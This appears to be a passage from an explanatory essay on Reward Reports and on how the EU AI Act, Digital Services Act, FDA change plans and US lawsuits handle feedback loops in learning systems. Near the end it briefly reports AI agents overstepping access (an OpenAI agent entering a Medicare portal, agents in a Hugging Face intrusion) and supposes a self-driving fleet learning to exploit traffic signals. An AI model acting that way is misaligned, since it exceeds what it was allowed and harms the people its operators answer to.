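Gilbert and colleagues' main example is a Reward Report for a real system, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022. They wrote the report themselves, using Meta's public documents and correspondence with the chatbot's developers.

They identify all three feedback loops in Meta's chatbot. They count its larger language model, with 175 billion parameters, as a form of control feedback. The buttons for rating replies provide behavioural feedback, because Meta planned to use the ratings in later training. They consider Meta's plan to release conversation data, so that other researchers could improve future chatbots, a constructive kind of exogenous feedback.

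The first of these is unconvincing, because a model's size isn't a feedback loop. A better example in the full report is BlenderBot's use of its memory of earlier messages to write its next reply. The report also raises a less welcome kind of exogenous feedback. Meta filtered out ratings from people it classified as trolls, and Gilbert and colleagues ask how Meta would update the filter once trolls learned to evade it.

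Other questions are how often Meta will retrain the model, how much users' ratings will count relative to paid workers' labels, what would make Meta take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. Meta had not published a retraining schedule, and its developers had not specified an event that would trigger a review. Gilbert and colleagues could only suggest that a review might be triggered by a scandal like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users tricked into posting offensive messages.

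The report is most useful on the quality of the ratings. Users reacted positively to about 4% of the large model's messages and marked about 1% as off topic and another 1% as nonsensical or incorrect. More than 90% of messages had no rating. If people rate only the best and worst replies, the training data will contain little information about ordinary ones. Tests by paid workers had a different weakness, because their conversations lasted only 15 messages.

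The example also shows how incomplete such a report can be. Gilbert and colleagues left two fields blank, one on unusual engineering choices and one on how Meta measured the reward and what biases might result. They list users' votes among the performance metrics but describe the reward as minimising safety risk. A reader therefore can't tell what the system was optimising, which is the main thing a Reward Report is meant to explain. According to the changelog, Meta had made no updates by January 2023, so the example doesn't show how the format would be used to track a system through a series of changes.

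### Has anyone adopted it?

No company appears to have published a Reward Report on a system it runs, and the project's website names no adopters. Gilbert and colleagues have organised a workshop to try out and criticise the format, and invite volunteers to write reports on well-known systems. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, explains that the burden falls on the public because the corporations involved are largely unregulated. But volunteers can't fill in a company's reward function or retraining schedule unless the company tells them.

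Companies sometimes publish the kind of information that belongs in a changelog. OpenAI, writing about the April 2025 ChatGPT update, and Cursor, writing about its broken tool calls, both explained what they changed, what went wrong and what they did next. But the companies chose which episodes to describe, and nobody outside can check their accounts against a complete record.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

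The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly addresses one feedback loop. Most of the Act's duties fall on the providers of *high-risk* systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops that remain.

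This fits the example of the two districts with equal crime almost exactly, and in the white paper's terms it is behavioural feedback. The rule is narrower than that category because it covers only biased outputs. Composer's needless questions also came from a behavioural loop, but few people would call them biased. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its weights are fixed during use but its provider replaces them every month.

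The Act's list of high-risk uses limits the rule further. The list includes credit scoring, so the rule could cover a lender's model. Video recommenders, coding assistants and petrol pricing are not listed as such, and the list also seems to exclude software that forecasts crime by place without assessing individuals.

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. If every retraining counted as one, a learning system would need constant reassessment. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. For example, a lender's software company might plan to refit its model every month on the same kinds of data, and to reject any version that widened the gap in approval rates between two groups by more than two percentage points.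 Adding borrowers' social media posts would fall outside the exemption, because it wasn't in the plan. No one can plan borrowers' responses in the way a provider plans changes to the system.

Monitoring after release is meant to catch problems the plan missed. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. One purpose, according to the AI Act Explorer, a website that reproduces the law, is to deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption to critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights, but a gradual shift in who gets credit might never produce an event that looks like an incident.

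The monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from police forces. This exclusion is understandable, but an investigator may need patrol records to find a feedback loop.

These duties are not yet in full effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July to simplify the Act, postponed the main high-risk rules (including Article 15), which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission can no longer impose a standard monitoring plan. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

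Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For example, a credit-scoring product first sold in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. The amended article doesn't specify whether repeated retraining counts as a significant design change. This omission is awkward because a system's behaviour can change a great deal while its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

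### Yearly assessments for large platforms

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closer to addressing exogenous feedback. It applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess risks to society at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to public debate, minors and people's mental wellbeing, and the assessment must consider how the design of recommender systems contributes to them. Platforms must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit every year.

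An assessment of this kind could have covered the Polish party's turn to negative posts, which had nothing to do with the accuracy of Facebook's predictions. But Facebook's staff would have had to look for the effect. Under the Omnibus, these assessments, the mitigation and the audits are also the starting point for examining AI built into very large platforms under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises those systems and can investigate breaches afterwards.

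In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app. TikTok rejected the finding. Kuaishou's retention agent was rewarded when users soon reopened the app, so a regulator can see a warning sign in the same measure that a team is trying to improve. A platform that tracked such a measure for oversight would at least have to consider what a rise in it meant.

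### Planned changes and lawsuits in the United States

American law has nothing as general as the AI Act, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that resembles Article 43(4). A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

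Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set. This checks the behavioural loop at every update, but it relies on the test set being labelled correctly. If doctors have come to rely on the software, they may miss the same strokes it misses and label those scans as healthy. Both the training data and the test set would then contain the software's errors. Gilbert and colleagues cite a study in which doctors deferred to a wrong recommendation more often when it came with a paragraph of reasoning.

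Lawsuits, by contrast, start with an injury and trace it back to a design. Families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over features that they say made children compulsive users. The plaintiffs focus on the apps' design because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A jury in such a case has to decide whether a company's conduct harmed a particular person, but not whether the app used reinforcement learning or whether the recommender changed that person's preferences or merely served them.

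In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues match control feedback to antitrust law, behavioural feedback to liability law, and exogenous feedback to administrative law, which governs public agencies. The match with administrative law makes most sense when an agency buys a system. A police department that lets a vendor's forecasts direct its patrols may have handed over part of a public function without either side noticing, and the white paper discusses a proposal for courts to hold such systems to the same constitutional limits as the government. The other two matches are looser. The social media cases are about liability, but much of the alleged harm lies in how children's lives changed around the apps, which is closer to exogenous feedback. The antitrust rules on shared pricing software also fit loosely, because they concern what happens between firms.

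The instruments differ more clearly in who has to watch for the effect, and when.

| Instrument | Loop it mainly reaches | Who observes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Report (voluntary) | All three, if designers record them | The designers | At intervals they choose, and after a trigger |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Behavioural | The provider | No fixed interval |
| AI Act, monitoring | Control and behavioural | The provider | Throughout the system's life, under its own plan |
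| Digital Services Act | Exogenous | The platform, then an auditor | Yearly, and before critical new features |
| FDA change plan | Behavioural | The manufacturer | At each planned change |
| Design lawsuits | Any that injured the plaintiff | The plaintiff and the court | Once, after the harm |

### What a dated record can prove

In almost every row, the company that runs the system is also the first to look for its harms. It has the best data, but also a reason not to look too hard, which a Reward Report may strengthen. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm whatever it intended, but under negligence a claimant must show that the producer failed to prevent harm it could have foreseen. Gilbert and colleagues argue that Reward Reports would help claimants by making harms more foreseeable. A company's lawyers could take the same argument as a reason to write down as little as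 possible, which may partly explain the lack of adopters. A legal duty to keep the record would weaken this incentive, though a company could still fill in the fields vaguely.

Exogenous effects are a harder problem because designers can't list an effect that hasn't occurred to them. Gilbert and colleagues call exogenous feedback unavoidable in practice and think it unrealistic to describe every possible specification beforehand. Their best answer is the trigger that lets an outside group demand an audit. BuzzFeed's staff could notice their problem whether or not Facebook had predicted it, but they had no way to make Facebook investigate.

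Frequent updates also make periodic review difficult. A yearly assessment of a system that changes every five hours covers more than 1,700 versions. A company could log each version automatically, but people would still have to decide which changes mattered.

Gilbert and colleagues argue for keeping dated Reward Reports, which they call "design receipts", because successive versions would clarify who was responsible for each part of the specification and why it changed. If a fleet of self-driving cars learned to exploit the traffic signals in a residential area, successive reports might show whether the designers had failed to document the behaviour, the city had approved the fleet despite a warning, or the fleet's managers had hidden the warning. The argument covers only foreseeable harms, because Gilbert and colleagues write that nobody can assign responsibility for a harm that could not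 have been foreseen, even if it is in principle traceable to a design choice.

I know of no study that tests the attribution argument by comparing investigations with and without a Reward Report, so the evidence is indirect. In a 2022 workshop paper, Gilbert and colleagues cite Facebook, which adjusted hundreds of settings several times a day. A former employee said the system had grown so complex that data scientists couldn't trace its bad effects back to the effort to increase meaningful interactions. This shows the need for a record, but not that a record would have been enough, since the effects of so many changes would have overlapped.

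Stored records have helped answer simpler questions. OpenAI reviewed old runs and found that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and outsiders used the records of the Hugging Face intrusion to establish what the agents had done. Those records didn't show whether earlier training had caused the intrusion. A changelog couldn't show that either, but OpenAI could use one to choose which rewards to remove in an experiment.

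The German petrol stations provide the best evidence that adoption dates matter. Researchers could link pricing software to higher margins because the law required stations to report their price changes to a public database, which no station controlled. But they had to infer when each station had started using the software, a date that the first part of a Reward Report would have given them.
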